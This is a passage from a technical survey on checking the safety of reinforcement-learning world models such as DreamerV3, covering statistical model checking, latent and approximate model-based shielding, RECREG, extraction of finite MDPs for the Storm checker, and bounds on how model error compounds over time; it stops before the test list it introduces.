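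SMT solvers extend SAT solvers with arithmetic, so the formula could include real-valued weights and even Dreamer's recurrent state. The state space wouldn't have to be finite, since the formula only describes $T$ steps. Say and Sanner mention a related planner that translates networks with piecewise linear units into mixed-integer programs with continuous variables. But Dreamer's gated recurrent unit contains smooth nonlinear functions, which are much harder for solvers, and its state would need 600 real variables at every step.

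A more basic problem is how to define $R$ for a random model. The definition matters a lot for the cart in the first example. If the cart goes slowly, it will most likely stay in the corridor (probability 0.6), and if it goes fast, it will most likely reach the goal, but a collision has probability 0.1 or 0.2.

| Meaning of a transition | Question | Answer for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| the most likely outcome | does a path to a collision exist? | no |
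| any outcome with positive probability | does a path to a collision exist? | yes |
| all outcomes with their probabilities | is the probability at most 0.25 under every policy? | yes |
| all outcomes with their probabilities | is the probability at most 0.2 under every policy? | no |

The first reading makes a learned model deterministic and removes every accident that is not the most likely outcome. The second is useless for a softmax predictor because it makes every code a possible successor of every other. As a compromise, $R$ might allow only classes with a probability of at least 1%. But 31 of a variable's 32 classes could then each fall just below the threshold, so the formula could ignore almost 31% of that variable's probability. The absence of a path to a collision under such a threshold is therefore only weak evidence that a collision is unlikely.

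A path solver can still disprove a probability bound. For a fixed policy, one asks the solver for a path to a collision, adds the path's probability to a running total, excludes that path and repeats. If the cart always goes slowly, the paths that end in a collision at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities 0.1, 0.06, 0.036 and 0.0216. These sum to 0.2176, so four paths show that the collision probability exceeds 0.2. Proving that it never exceeds 0.25 requires accounting for infinitely many paths, which the equation from the start of the analysis does in one line. In a world model with millions of likely successors per step, each path may be so improbable that the total stays near zero after a million queries, even if a collision is almost certain.

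## Sampling the model instead of enumerating it

Unlike a path solver, random simulation works well when a probability is spread over millions of paths, because it samples each path in proportion to its probability. If a collision is almost certain, almost every simulated path contains one, and the share of paths with a collision estimates the collision probability. Researchers have used this method, called statistical model checking, in several sets of experiments to check actions in Dreamer's latent space, where listing the states is infeasible.

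### How many trajectories are enough

An estimate for one moment and one policy takes four steps:

1. Start from the current recurrent state $h$ and code $z$.
2. Let the policy pick an action, compute the next recurrent state and sample the next code.
3. Repeat this for $T$ steps and record a 1 if the violation head marks any step as unsafe, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Simulate $m$ such trajectories and average the results.

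Each trajectory is then a biased coin flip. Let $p$ be the model's true probability of a violation within $T$ steps and $\hat p$ the average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

To keep this chance below $\delta$, one needs

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this is $5.298 / 0.005$, or 1,060 trajectories. The formula does not include the number of states, so the same number of trajectories is enough for both the cart, with its three states, and DreamerV2, with its $2^{160}$ codes and continuous memory.

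| Margin $\varepsilon$ | Trajectories for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | about 2.6 million |

More confidence is cheap. Lowering $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% raises the number from 1,060 to 1,981, while halving the margin quadruples it.

### Latent shielding

He et al. used such simulations to build a shield, a filter that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces dangerous ones. Earlier shields needed a hand-written model of the environment or access to its simulator, but this method, called latent shielding, uses the world model instead.

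Before each real action, the shield simulates a few trajectories that begin with that action and continue with the agent's policy. It adds a little random noise to the later actions to widen the range of trajectories. If the share of unsafe trajectories exceeds a threshold (15% in the driving task below), the shield tries other actions until it finds a safe trajectory. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

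The specifications come from a fragment of temporal logic in which a finite sequence of steps is enough to show that a formula holds. In the experiments, the agent must stay out of red squares, or avoid falling off a cliff, until the episode ends. The shield checks only a few steps ahead. It simulated 20 trajectories of 2 steps in a grid world with image observations, and 10 trajectories of 6 steps in a task where a car must stop close to a cliff. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives estimates from these samples margins of error of 0.30 and 0.43, so they can serve only as rough warnings. Safety in the real environment also depends on how accurate the model is.

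They compared the shield with an unshielded Dreamer agent and with a shield that queries the true simulator. The table gives the mean reward and the mean number of violations per test episode, over five training runs:

| Environment | Latent shield | No shield | Simulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed grid | 15,067 / 0.30 | 13,148 / 2.25 | 12,468 / 0 |
| randomly generated grids | 8,084 / 4.50 | 6,825 / 33.7 | 1,938 / 0 |
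| cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 8.57 / 0 | 10.76 / 0 | 10.50 / 0 |
| cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 8.10 / 0.18 | 6.63 / 0.54 | 7.10 / 0.22 |

Latent shielding cut test violations by a factor of about seven in both grid worlds. The differences in the last row are small compared with the spread between episodes. A fourth agent, trained with a model-free method that limits expected violations, did worse than the agent with latent shielding on both measures in every environment.

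The shield helped less during training, because the model must be trained on examples of violations before it can predict them. On the generated grids, the agent committed 14,018 violations in training with the shield and 15,309 without it. He et al. found that a shield with an untrained violation head can stop the agent from exploring, so they switched it on only after the model had trained for a while.

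### Approximate model-based shielding

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) built a more careful version on DreamerV3 in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and derived a sample size for it. The property they check is that, with probability at least $1 - \Delta$, a condition holds at each of the next $n$ steps. The condition can combine several labels, such as "no collision, and stop if the light is red".

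The method trains two policies. The task policy maximizes reward, and the backup policy minimizes a cost that the model predicts for unsafe states. For each proposed action, the shield does the following:

1. It simulates 512 trajectories of 15 steps, beginning with the proposed action and continuing with the task policy.
2. It adds up the predicted costs along each trajectory, discounting later ones by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Two critic networks estimate the cost that lies beyond step 15, and the shield uses the lower estimate to avoid false alarms.
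3. It counts a trajectory as safe if the total is below $\gamma^{29} C$, where $C$ is the cost of a violation. A single violation within 30 steps would cost at least that much.
4. It accepts the action if the share of safe trajectories is at least $1 - \Delta + \varepsilon$. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.09$, the required share of safe trajectories is 0.99, so the shield accepts an action only if at most 5 of the 512 trajectories are unsafe. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the sampling error reaches 0.09 is at most 0.05%. But this calculation assumes that the trajectories come from the true dynamics and that every label is correct.

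A second theorem covers trajectories from a learned model. It requires the model's next-state distribution to be within $\varepsilon/n$ of the true one in every state, measured by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Half of the margin covers the model's error and half covers sampling error, so the number of trajectories rises fourfold, to 4,239 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$. For 512 trajectories and a margin of 0.09, the theorem gives a failure probability of 25% rather than 0.05%.

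The condition $\varepsilon/n$ is also too weak by a factor of two. For a margin of 0.09 and 30 steps, it allows an error of 0.003 per step, and according to the proof, the probability over all 30 steps is then off by at most 0.045. But if the real environment never produces a collision and the model produces one with probability 0.003 at every step, the difference after 30 steps is $1 - 0.997^{30}$, or about 0.086. Requiring $\varepsilon/(2n)$ fixes the proof. Goodall and Belardinelli call the requirement that the bound hold in every state a strong assumption, and suggest that the states relevant to safety may be enough.

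They tested the method on five Atari games, with one training run of 10 million steps per game. The comparison includes unshielded DreamerV3 and a Lagrangian version, which subtracts an adaptive penalty for violations from the reward.

| Game | Violations: shield | No shield | Lagrangian | Best score: shield | No shield | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 12,638 | 18,745 | 16,802 | 44,467 | 14,738 | 19,832 |
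| DoubleDunk | 66,248 | 877,499 | 359,018 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 132,147 | 167,933 | 174,217 | 2,367 | 2,369 | 2,365 |
| KungFuMaster | 10,936 | 427,476 | 567,559 | 117,200 | 97,000 | 97,200 |
| Seaquest | 40,147 | 73,641 | 64,679 | 145,550 | 4,860 | 1,940 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in KungFuMaster. In Enduro, a racing game, two model-free agents without a safety mechanism had fewer violations than the shielded agent. With only one run per game, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The counts also don't test the 90% requirement, which would take a record of how often a violation followed within 30 steps of an accepted action.

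Higher scores with fewer violations are plausible in these games because being hit or running out of oxygen usually ends the chance to score. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) reports tests on tasks in which safety and reward conflict. In Safety Gym, a simulated vehicle must reach goals while avoiding hazards, which often lie on the shortest route. The original shield gave very uneven results there, probably because the task policy kept heading for the hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so neither made progress.

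The remedy was to teach the task policy about violations as well. Goodall and Belardinelli tried a simple penalty and two variants that also reduce the reward signal from unsafe behaviour. The table gives the range over the three versions, each averaged over five runs:

| Task | Violations: shield | Lagrangian | Return: shield | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 9,354–13,937 | 24,996 | 17.3–18.2 | 19.2 |
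| PointGoal2 | 29,720–30,839 | 52,157 | 9.2–10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 11,423–14,500 | 28,639 | 5.9–8.9 | 11.2 |

The shield roughly halved violations but lowered the return, by about a third or more in PointGoal2. In a run ten times as long on PointGoal1, the version with the simple penalty became unstable, while the other two did not.

The 2024 paper also extends the theorem to continuous states and actions by requiring a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$ in every state, which implies the stricter $\varepsilon/(2n)$ bound on total variation distance. With the Atari settings, the limit is $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$ nats. Training DreamerV3 reduces a related KL, but with free bits, lowering it below 1 nat doesn't reduce the loss, so a low training loss can't show that the condition holds.

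### RECREG

Checking the task policy can make the shield intervene too early. If that policy would drive into a wall 20 steps from now, the shield intervenes immediately, even though there is plenty of time to brake. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes recovery-based shielding, which simulates taking the proposed action once and then following the backup policy, so it intervenes only when the backup policy might no longer be able to prevent a violation.

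RECREG also handles a larger class of properties, regular safety properties, whose violations a finite automaton can recognize from the sequence of labels so far. In Seaquest, one such property is that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. No single frame shows whether the agent has broken this rule, so the automaton needs about 30 states to count the steps. In a finite MDP, one pairs each state with an automaton state and computes the probability of reaching a pair marked unsafe. The DreamerV3 version instead trains a cost head to predict violations from $(h, z)$, so the recurrent state has to encode the step count.

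The shield accepts an action at step $t$ if the estimated risk is at most $\varepsilon_t$. According to the main theorem, the probability of ever violating the property is at most $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy's risk from every starting state is below $\varepsilon$ and the step budgets $\varepsilon_t$ sum to at most $\varepsilon$. The proof overlooks a case. Let $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with a budget of 0.05 for each of two steps:

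- At the first step, every action has a 9% risk. The shield rejects the proposed action, and the backup policy takes the same risk.
- If the agent survives, the next proposed action has a 4% risk, which is within the budget, so the shield accepts it. Under the backup policy, there would be no further risk.

Both conditions of the theorem hold, but the total risk is $0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.04$, or about 12.6%. The conditions guarantee only that the total risk is at most $2\varepsilon$, because the backup policy can use up $\varepsilon$ before the shield accepts any action. Halving both limits restores the intended bound.

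A further assumption is that every excessive risk shows up within some fixed horizon, which can be long. In the earlier example, where the system stays where it is with probability 0.999 at each step and eventually crashes with probability 0.25, the crash probability takes 511 steps to reach 0.1.

RECREG has a version for small environments that estimates transitions by counting. Its guarantee depends on the number of states, so the independence from that number holds only for checking a model, not for learning one. For 172 states, four actions, a horizon of 30, a margin of 0.05 and $\delta = 0.01$, the explicit bound in the proof requires about 94 million visits to each state-action pair.

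In tests on small environments, RECREG met the required safety probability in almost all cases, falling short mainly in the larger ones. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared a version of RECREG that is given the true transitions with ProbShield, a shield that is also given them. In a small Pac-Man game, RECREG's return was 0.995 and ProbShield's was 0.966, and both stayed above the required 99% safety. In a media-streaming task, RECREG had the better return (−21.4 against −26.0), but its measured safety was 95.1%, below the required 96%, though the difference was within the reported error.

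In Seaquest, RECREG with DreamerV3 had a low violation rate and achieved higher returns than approximate model-based shielding and a Lagrangian agent. The comparison covered the rule about divers and a second one about surfacing, oxygen and enemies. Good play largely satisfies the second rule, so unconstrained DreamerV3 also had few violations of it.

These experiments used a fixed budget of 0.01 per step in episodes of up to 27,000 steps. The budgets sum to as much as 270, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the risk of a whole episode. Limiting that risk to 10% and dividing it evenly across the steps would allow $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ per step. To confirm a risk this small with 99% confidence, the shield would need to sample about 1.2 million trajectories without a violation before every action.

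### What the samples leave out

Small probabilities are generally difficult to estimate by sampling. If a violation has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is only a 10% chance that 1,060 trajectories contain one. If none do, the probability of a violation is below 0.43% with 99% confidence. This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's margin of 5%, but it is still 43 times the true value.

Each estimate also applies to only one policy. A cart that always goes fast collides with probability 0.2, and simulating that policy will never show that going slowly raises the probability to 0.25. A bound that holds for $K$ policies at once requires $\ln(2K/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ trajectories for each policy. For 1,000 policies, a margin of 0.05 and $\delta = 0.01$, that is 2,442 each, or 2.4 million in total. Even a model with 172 states and two actions has $2^{172}$ policies that pick a fixed action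 in every state.

A more practical approach is to train a policy to cause violations, by reversing the sign of the backup policy's objective, and then sample its trajectories in the model. If 30% of them contain violations, the model's maximum violation probability over all policies is at least 30%, apart from sampling error. But a low rate is only weak evidence that the maximum is low, because the training may have missed a more dangerous policy.

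Long horizons create problems beyond computing time. For the system that stays put with probability 0.999 at each step, trajectories must run for about 4,600 steps before 99% of them have ended, while Dreamer's policies learn from 15 imagined steps. Approximate model-based shielding uses critics to estimate what happens after the simulated steps, but the critics are trained networks, and the sample-size theorem doesn't cover their errors.

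### What discrete codes still add

None of these methods needs discrete latents. They simulate the full pair $(h, z)$, so the code doesn't have to be a complete state, and they don't have to store a transition table or cut off unlikely successors. He et al., for example, used the architecture of the first Dreamer, whose latents are continuous. Discrete codes are therefore not a reason to prefer one world model over another for shielding one policy over a short horizon.

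Discrete codes matter more when the code is the whole state and states recur. A model checker can then solve the equations for the maximum over all policies, account for cycles of any length, and compute small probabilities without having to sample rare events. A sampled estimate for one step is little use for the next, so the shield has to sample again before every action.

Discreteness can also improve sampling when the model has a recurrent state. If the rule for unsafe codes has a small decision diagram, weighted model counting gives the exact probability $u_t$ that the next code is unsafe. The sampler can then draw only safe codes and record $1 - \prod_t (1 - u_t)$ for each trajectory. The average of these values is an unbiased estimate of the violation probability. If $u_t$ is 0.0001 at each of 30 steps, every trajectory gives the correct value, about 0.3%, whereas 1,060 ordinary trajectories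 would contain about three violations. For DreamerV3, both estimates also include the artificial risk from uniform mixing. With continuous latents, calculating $u_t$ requires an integral over the unsafe region, and that integral usually has no simple formula.

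## Judging the result: an end-to-end trial and the gap to the real environment

Solving the equations of a finite MDP and sampling trajectories both give probabilities only for the learned model. To judge these probabilities, one needs to know how far the real environment can differ from the model. Few researchers have taken a discrete world model from observations to a model checker and back to the environment. The most direct attempt is the prototype that Hudák and colleagues presented at a workshop in May 2026.

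### The Gumbel state space model

The prototype keeps Dreamer's general layout but makes everything that one step passes to the next discrete. Write $x_t$ for the observation, $z_t$ for the code, $m_t$ for a discrete memory value and $a_t$ for the action. The Gumbel state space model then has three main networks:

- The encoder maps $x_t$ to a distribution over codes, which consist of several categorical variables.
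- The sequence model maps $(z_t, m_t, a_t)$ to a distribution over the next pair $(z_{t+1}, m_{t+1})$.
- The decoder turns the predicted code into a predicted observation.

Two other networks use the same pair, $(z, m)$, to predict the reward and whether the episode ends. Nothing else passes from one step to the next, so this pair is the whole state by design.

The name comes from the Gumbel-softmax, a way of drawing a class that lets gradients through. It adds random noise $g_k$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each class's probability $\pi_k$ and applies a softmax with a temperature $\tau$:

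$$y_k = \frac{\exp\big((\ln \pi_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

With probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and noise (0.1, 1.5, −0.4), the result is (0.445, 0.516, 0.039) at $\tau = 1$ and (0.187, 0.813, 0.000) at $\tau = 0.1$. As the temperature approaches zero, the result approaches a one-hot vector, here with the 1 in the second class. Hudák and colleagues prefer this method to DreamerV2's straight-through gradient because that gradient is biased. However, a network trained on blended vectors receives inputs that the finite MDP doesn't contain, so the temperature should be low by the end of training.

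Extracting the finite model is a plain loop:

1. List every pair of a code and a memory value.
2. For each pair and each action, run the sequence model once and store its output as a row of the transition table.
3. Run the other two networks on each pair to get its reward and to find out whether the episode ends there.

With 256 codes, 16 memory values and three actions, the loop runs a small network 12,288 times and stores at most about 50 million probabilities, which gives a model that Storm can solve.

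Strictly speaking, the result is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), because the agent can compute the code from an observation but cannot see the memory value. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is intractable in general. A safety check can avoid this by treating the memory as visible. This only adds policies, so the maximum probability of a violation can rise but not fall.

The discrete memory comes from work on policies. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extracted small finite controllers from recurrent policy networks and evaluated them with Storm. They had the POMDP itself, so Storm's result for a controller was right even if the controller imitated its network badly. A finite world model imitates the environment, so if it does that badly, Storm's result can be wrong for the real environment.

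### Ten digits in 256 codes

The first trial used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The actions increased the digit by one, decreased it by one or left it alone, with a small chance of a wrong result. For example, an increment became a decrement 10% of the time. The world model in this trial had 256 codes, no memory, and no networks for reward or episode end. The digit labels served only to generate the data.

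The model learned to predict suitable images, but most of its states had no clear meaning. Ten codes would be enough for ten digits, and the model had 256. When Hudák and colleagues decoded them all, only about ten gave completely clear images. The rest, about 96%, gave blurry digits or mixtures of several, including a gradual transition from 3 to 8, so they have no obvious label.

This did little visible harm in the trial, because transitions from ordinary codes mostly led to other ordinary codes. Hudák and colleagues warn that even a small probability of reaching the other codes could be fatal for model checking. Using fewer codes doesn't solve the problem, because smaller latent spaces represented the digits less well. Hudák and colleagues suggest pruning unlikely states, which is safe only if the removed probability goes to a sink state.

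The published results are images rather than probabilities, so it is unclear whether the model learned the 10% error rate. If it did, the extracted MDP should give nearly the right probability of reaching 6 from 3 in three increments, which is $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and would be easy to check.

### From Storm back to the environment

The second trial ran the full loop. A random policy collected data, the model learned from them, and Storm computed a policy for the extracted MDP. That policy then acted in the real environment by encoding each observation and looking up the action, which produced data for the next round. The benchmarks were CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and several finite MDPs written in the PRISM language. The learner could access these MDPs only through a simulator.

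Hudák and colleagues report that Storm's policies were competitive with those of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no world model, but they give no figures. They also report four faults.

Training was unstable. Storm's policies are deterministic, so they often visit too few situations for the model to learn anything new. Adding occasional random actions helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

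The codes also tended to collapse. When observations are short vectors instead of images, the reconstruction loss carries less weight than the loss for predicting the next code, which the encoder can reduce by mapping everything to a few codes. In the PRISM benchmarks, the final quality depended heavily on how well the encoder happened to separate the states at the start, and later training didn't add the missing distinctions.

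A third fault is that the sequence model's predicted codes did not mean quite the same as the encoder's, so imagined sequences drifted away from what should have happened. When Hudák and colleagues decoded each predicted code into an observation and encoded that observation again, the sequences behaved as intended. The extracted table omits this extra step, so it describes the sequences that drift.

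The table could account for the effect of decoding each code and encoding the image again. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability that the encoder assigns code $j$ to the decoded image of code $i$. If $p$ is a row predicted by the sequence model, the corrected row is $pC$. For 256 codes, computing $C$ takes 256 decodings. Whether this correction makes a checker's result more accurate is untested.

Finally, the networks that predict reward and episode end had trouble with rare events. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a collision is usually a rare event that ends the episode.

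A competitive policy shows only that the table ranks the actions well. The PRISM benchmarks would allow a much stricter test. Storm can compute the true probability of a property from the original program, and we can compare it with the probability Storm computes from the extracted MDP.

The paper calls itself work in progress, and no later version seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

### How model error reaches the answer

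Suppose that, in every state and for every action, the model's next-state distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the real one in total variation. The probability of any event in the next step then differs by at most $\varepsilon$. The error over $H$ steps follows from an imagined experiment in which the real system and the model run side by side, from the same state and under the same policy:

1. Two distributions within $\varepsilon$ of each other share at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of their probability. For example, the cart's action "slow" has probabilities (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). If the model gives (0.62, 0.08, 0.3), the shared part is $0.6 + 0.08 + 0.3 = 0.98$.
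2. One can therefore draw the two next states jointly so that they are equal with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
3. The two systems stay together for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$.
4. A property of these $H$ steps can hold in one system and fail in the other only if they have separated. Its probabilities therefore differ by at most

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^H.$$

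| Error per step $\varepsilon$ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove the same compounding for the distribution of the state after $H$ steps. (They sum the absolute differences between probabilities, which gives twice the total variation.) Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove it for whole sequences of labels, which covers every property of bounded length. Some papers, such as *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), use the simpler bound $\min\{1, H\varepsilon\}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two bounds hardly differ for 10 steps, but the simpler one reaches 1 at 100 steps.

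No smaller bound holds in general. If a robot crashes with probability 0.01 at every step and its model gives crashes zero probability, the real and modelled probabilities of a crash within 100 steps differ by about 0.63.

Because the bound holds for every policy, it also holds for the maximum over all policies. For a property without a time limit, the bound grows to 1 and becomes useless unless episodes end. If each step ends the episode with probability 0.01, an error of 0.001 per step can change the result by about 9%, as would losing 0.001 per step to a sink state. Lobel and Parr show that the older simulation lemma, a standard result on the value of a policy in an inaccurate model, is much too pessimistic here. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total variation of 0.01, the lemma limits the error to 99% of the largest possible value, while their bound limits it to 50%.

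The derivation makes three assumptions that trained models can easily violate.

The labels must be right, because this bound, like the one for latent MDPs, has no term for wrong labels.

The latent state must also be sufficient for prediction, meaning that the real environment's next code depends only on the current latent state and the action. In the example of the ball whose code leaves out its direction, the model matches the average frequencies exactly, but the model's distribution at the middle position is off by one half for each individual ball.

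$\varepsilon$ must also hold in every state that a policy can reach, but a test set gives only an average error. For a single policy, an average is enough for a weaker result: the chance that the model and the real environment separate within $H$ steps is at most $H$ times the average error over the real states that this policy visits. An average of 0.002 over 15 steps therefore allows an error of up to 3%. This argument does not extend to the maximum over all policies.

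The error is easiest to measure when both the environment and the encoder are deterministic. The real distribution then puts all its probability on one code, and the total variation equals 1 minus the probability the model gives to that code. In random environments, one needs to visit the same state many times or compare much coarser events, such as the labels.

Merging codes to shrink the model can also introduce errors. For example, eleven codes might have next-step crash probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Neighbouring codes differ by only 0.1, but repeatedly merging neighbours puts all eleven into one state. An action that leads to the code with crash probability 0 then looks the same as one that leads to the code with crash probability 1. Bian and Abate warn of a related weakness in a simpler definition of approximate bisimulation, under which reachability probabilities can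 differ by up to 1 after two steps, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Their own definition requires the same labels and a matching successor for each move, up to a probability of $\varepsilon$.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the check

The horizon bound treats every error as if it led straight to a collision. An interval MDP gives a more precise answer by representing the uncertainty in each transition probability with a lower and an upper limit. The checker then computes the worst result over all policies and all probabilities within the limits. Storm supports such models, as Volk and colleagues show in their tutorial with the fruit game and its uncertain die.

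To find the worst case for one row, the checker sorts the successors by their current values and gives each one its lower probability limit. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor until that successor reaches its upper limit, then to the next most dangerous, and so on.

Suppose each of the cart's transition probabilities may be off by up to 0.02. After "slow", the probability of a collision is then at most 0.12 and that of reaching the goal is at least 0.28, which leaves 0.60 for staying in the corridor. The equation $x = 0.12 + 0.60x$ gives $x = 0.30$. Going fast gives a collision probability of at most 0.22, so the upper limit for the maximum collision probability is 0.30. The most favourable probabilities give 0.20, so the true maximum lies between 0.20 and 0.30. The horizon bound for an unlimited number of steps is 1, which rules out no value. The interval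 result is tighter because the calculation accounts for the cart soon leaving the corridor.

Intervals become loose when a row has many successors. If each of 200 probabilities may be off by 0.01, the limits may allow half of them to rise by 0.01 each, for a total increase of 1. Giving every code that the model never predicts an interval from 0 to $\varepsilon$ is also impractical. For such rows, one can instead move a probability of $\varepsilon$ from the least dangerous successors to a sink state labelled "unsafe".

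The intervals must come from data, and all of them must hold at once. For 256 codes and three actions, a full transition table has 768 rows and 196,608 entries. For 95% confidence in all the entries together, Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.09 after 1,000 visits per row and 0.03 after 10,000. Visiting every row 10,000 times takes 7.7 million visits.

Delgrange describes a related idea called safe policy improvement. It keeps a set of models that fit the data, and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in all of them. Delgrange notes that these methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general state spaces. Hudák and colleagues plan to add statistical guarantees to their learned models. Neither approach would repair a wrong label or a missing part of the state, because intervals cover only the transition probabilities.

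### How accurate trained models are

For a horizon of 100 steps and a tolerance of 5%, the total variation error per step must stay below about 0.0005. Published studies rarely measure total variation, but their results give a rough idea of how far current models are from this threshold.

The most favourable evidence for discrete codes is the grid-world comparison by Meyer and colleagues. The codes helped small networks but not large ones, so they save capacity but aren't necessary for accuracy. In the simplest world, which has no wall, discrete and continuous latents did equally well. In the world with a wall, small continuous models rarely predicted that the agent would get through the gap, and their error rose steadily from about step 14 of 30. In the world with a door, they failed earlier, when the agent should have picked up the key. The discrete models stayed accurate there even though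 they were trained on random walks and tested on a policy that walked straight to the goal.

*Understanding the Effects of Discrete Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Delft University of Technology, reports a less favourable result. It compares categorical and continuous latents on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, using a fixed dataset and a deterministic environment. The discrete model performed worse and was much harder to train. It could generalize better than the continuous one, though with somewhat worse results on other measures, and its performance depended strongly on the number of categorical variables. Together, the two studies give no reason to assume that discrete latents make a model accurate.

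Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested prediction directly by having each model predict several steps ahead from the start of an episode, using recorded actions. They then compared the predicted latents with those the model computed from the real observations. Their score, latent rollout consistency, is the share of variance in the observed latents that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 100% at every horizon.

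On CartPole, DreamerV3 scored 95.2% after 10 steps and 81.9% after 30 when its input was the simulator's state, including velocities. With images as input, it scored 63.8% after 10 steps. These scores show errors building up within a second of simulated time in a very simple task, but they are not probabilities and can't replace $\varepsilon$ in the bound.

In a control experiment in the same study, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true simulator as the model and added noise to its transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but rollout consistency and reward fell, so probing the latents is not enough. Conversely, a collapsed model can be very easy to predict even though its codes have lost information about the state. A useful test therefore has to cover both the content of the codes and the transitions between them.

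The most worrying evidence for model checking concerns how world models behave under a new policy. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five world-model agents, froze each agent's world model and trained a new policy from scratch inside it. They then tested these policies in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

| Agent | Original policy | Policy trained in the frozen model | Atari games in which the new policy did worse |
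|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not tested |

The researchers also let an independent Pong player act inside the frozen models. In DreamerV3 the ball disappeared, in Simulus it reversed for no reason, and STORM stopped responding properly to actions. The predicted images had looked consistent under the agents' original policies. The problem also appeared in DIAMOND, which predicts pixels rather than discrete codes, so it isn't specific to discrete models.

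One explanation, from Lu, Xia and colleagues, is that such a model only has to be accurate near the current policy, because new data keep correcting it. They tested this by freezing the models at different stages while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but Simulus did not, so the explanation is incomplete. The results also come from a single training run per agent, and some of the low scores may be due to the difficulty of training a policy from scratch.

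Even so, a checker that maximizes over all policies is more vulnerable to model errors than these new policies are, because its maximum will include the effect of any error that raises the probability. It also can't detect errors that hide a danger, such as the ball vanishing, which makes a miss impossible in the model.

Extra training on the relevant object helps somewhat. Lu, Xia and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing the ball and retrained the models on a fixed dataset. In a separate test, in which policies learned from the generated images, the mean score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for DreamerV3 and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus, while STORM stayed at −21. Such a loss is worth considering before extracting a finite model to check a property about a small object.

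### Latent MDPs trained for verification

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez train their latent MDPs with an objective that includes the transition error that appears in the guarantee, and each latent code stores its labels as bits. Hudák's prototype has no error bound so far, and an unchanged Dreamer model has neither an error bound nor a manageable state space.

In 2023, the same three researchers published a successor, the Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP, which Hudák and colleagues consider the closest to their own work. It also uses binary codes but minimizes a Wasserstein distance between real and predicted trajectories. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The method avoids posterior collapse, but computing the distance exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the problem size. For complex models it therefore has to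 estimate the distance, which makes the abstraction less accurate.

An error bound helps only if the error is small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$ allows a difference of about 0.1 if the average transition error $L_P$ is 0.001, and almost any result if it is 0.01. Delgrange adds that current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. His example is a delivery robot that trained in a main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model has no data on the forklifts there, so it predicts that the shortcut is safe.

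If a new project has a known safety property and true labels are available, training a latent MDP for verification is better than extracting a finite model from an existing world model. Extraction makes sense mostly when retraining is impossible or when the result only has to identify situations worth testing.

### An acceptance checklist

Before any test, one should write down the property, the horizon, the set of policies and the highest acceptable risk, because these determine how much error the model may have. Suppose that the risk of a collision within 15 steps must stay below 10%. The checker finds a maximum of 3%, and another 1% of the probability goes to the sink state. This leaves 6% for model error, so $\varepsilon$ may be at most 0.004. With $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the model error adds 3%, and the upper bound on the risk is 7%, which meets the requirement. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$,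 it adds 7%, and the bound is 11%, so the real risk may or may not be below 10%.

The tests should run in this order:

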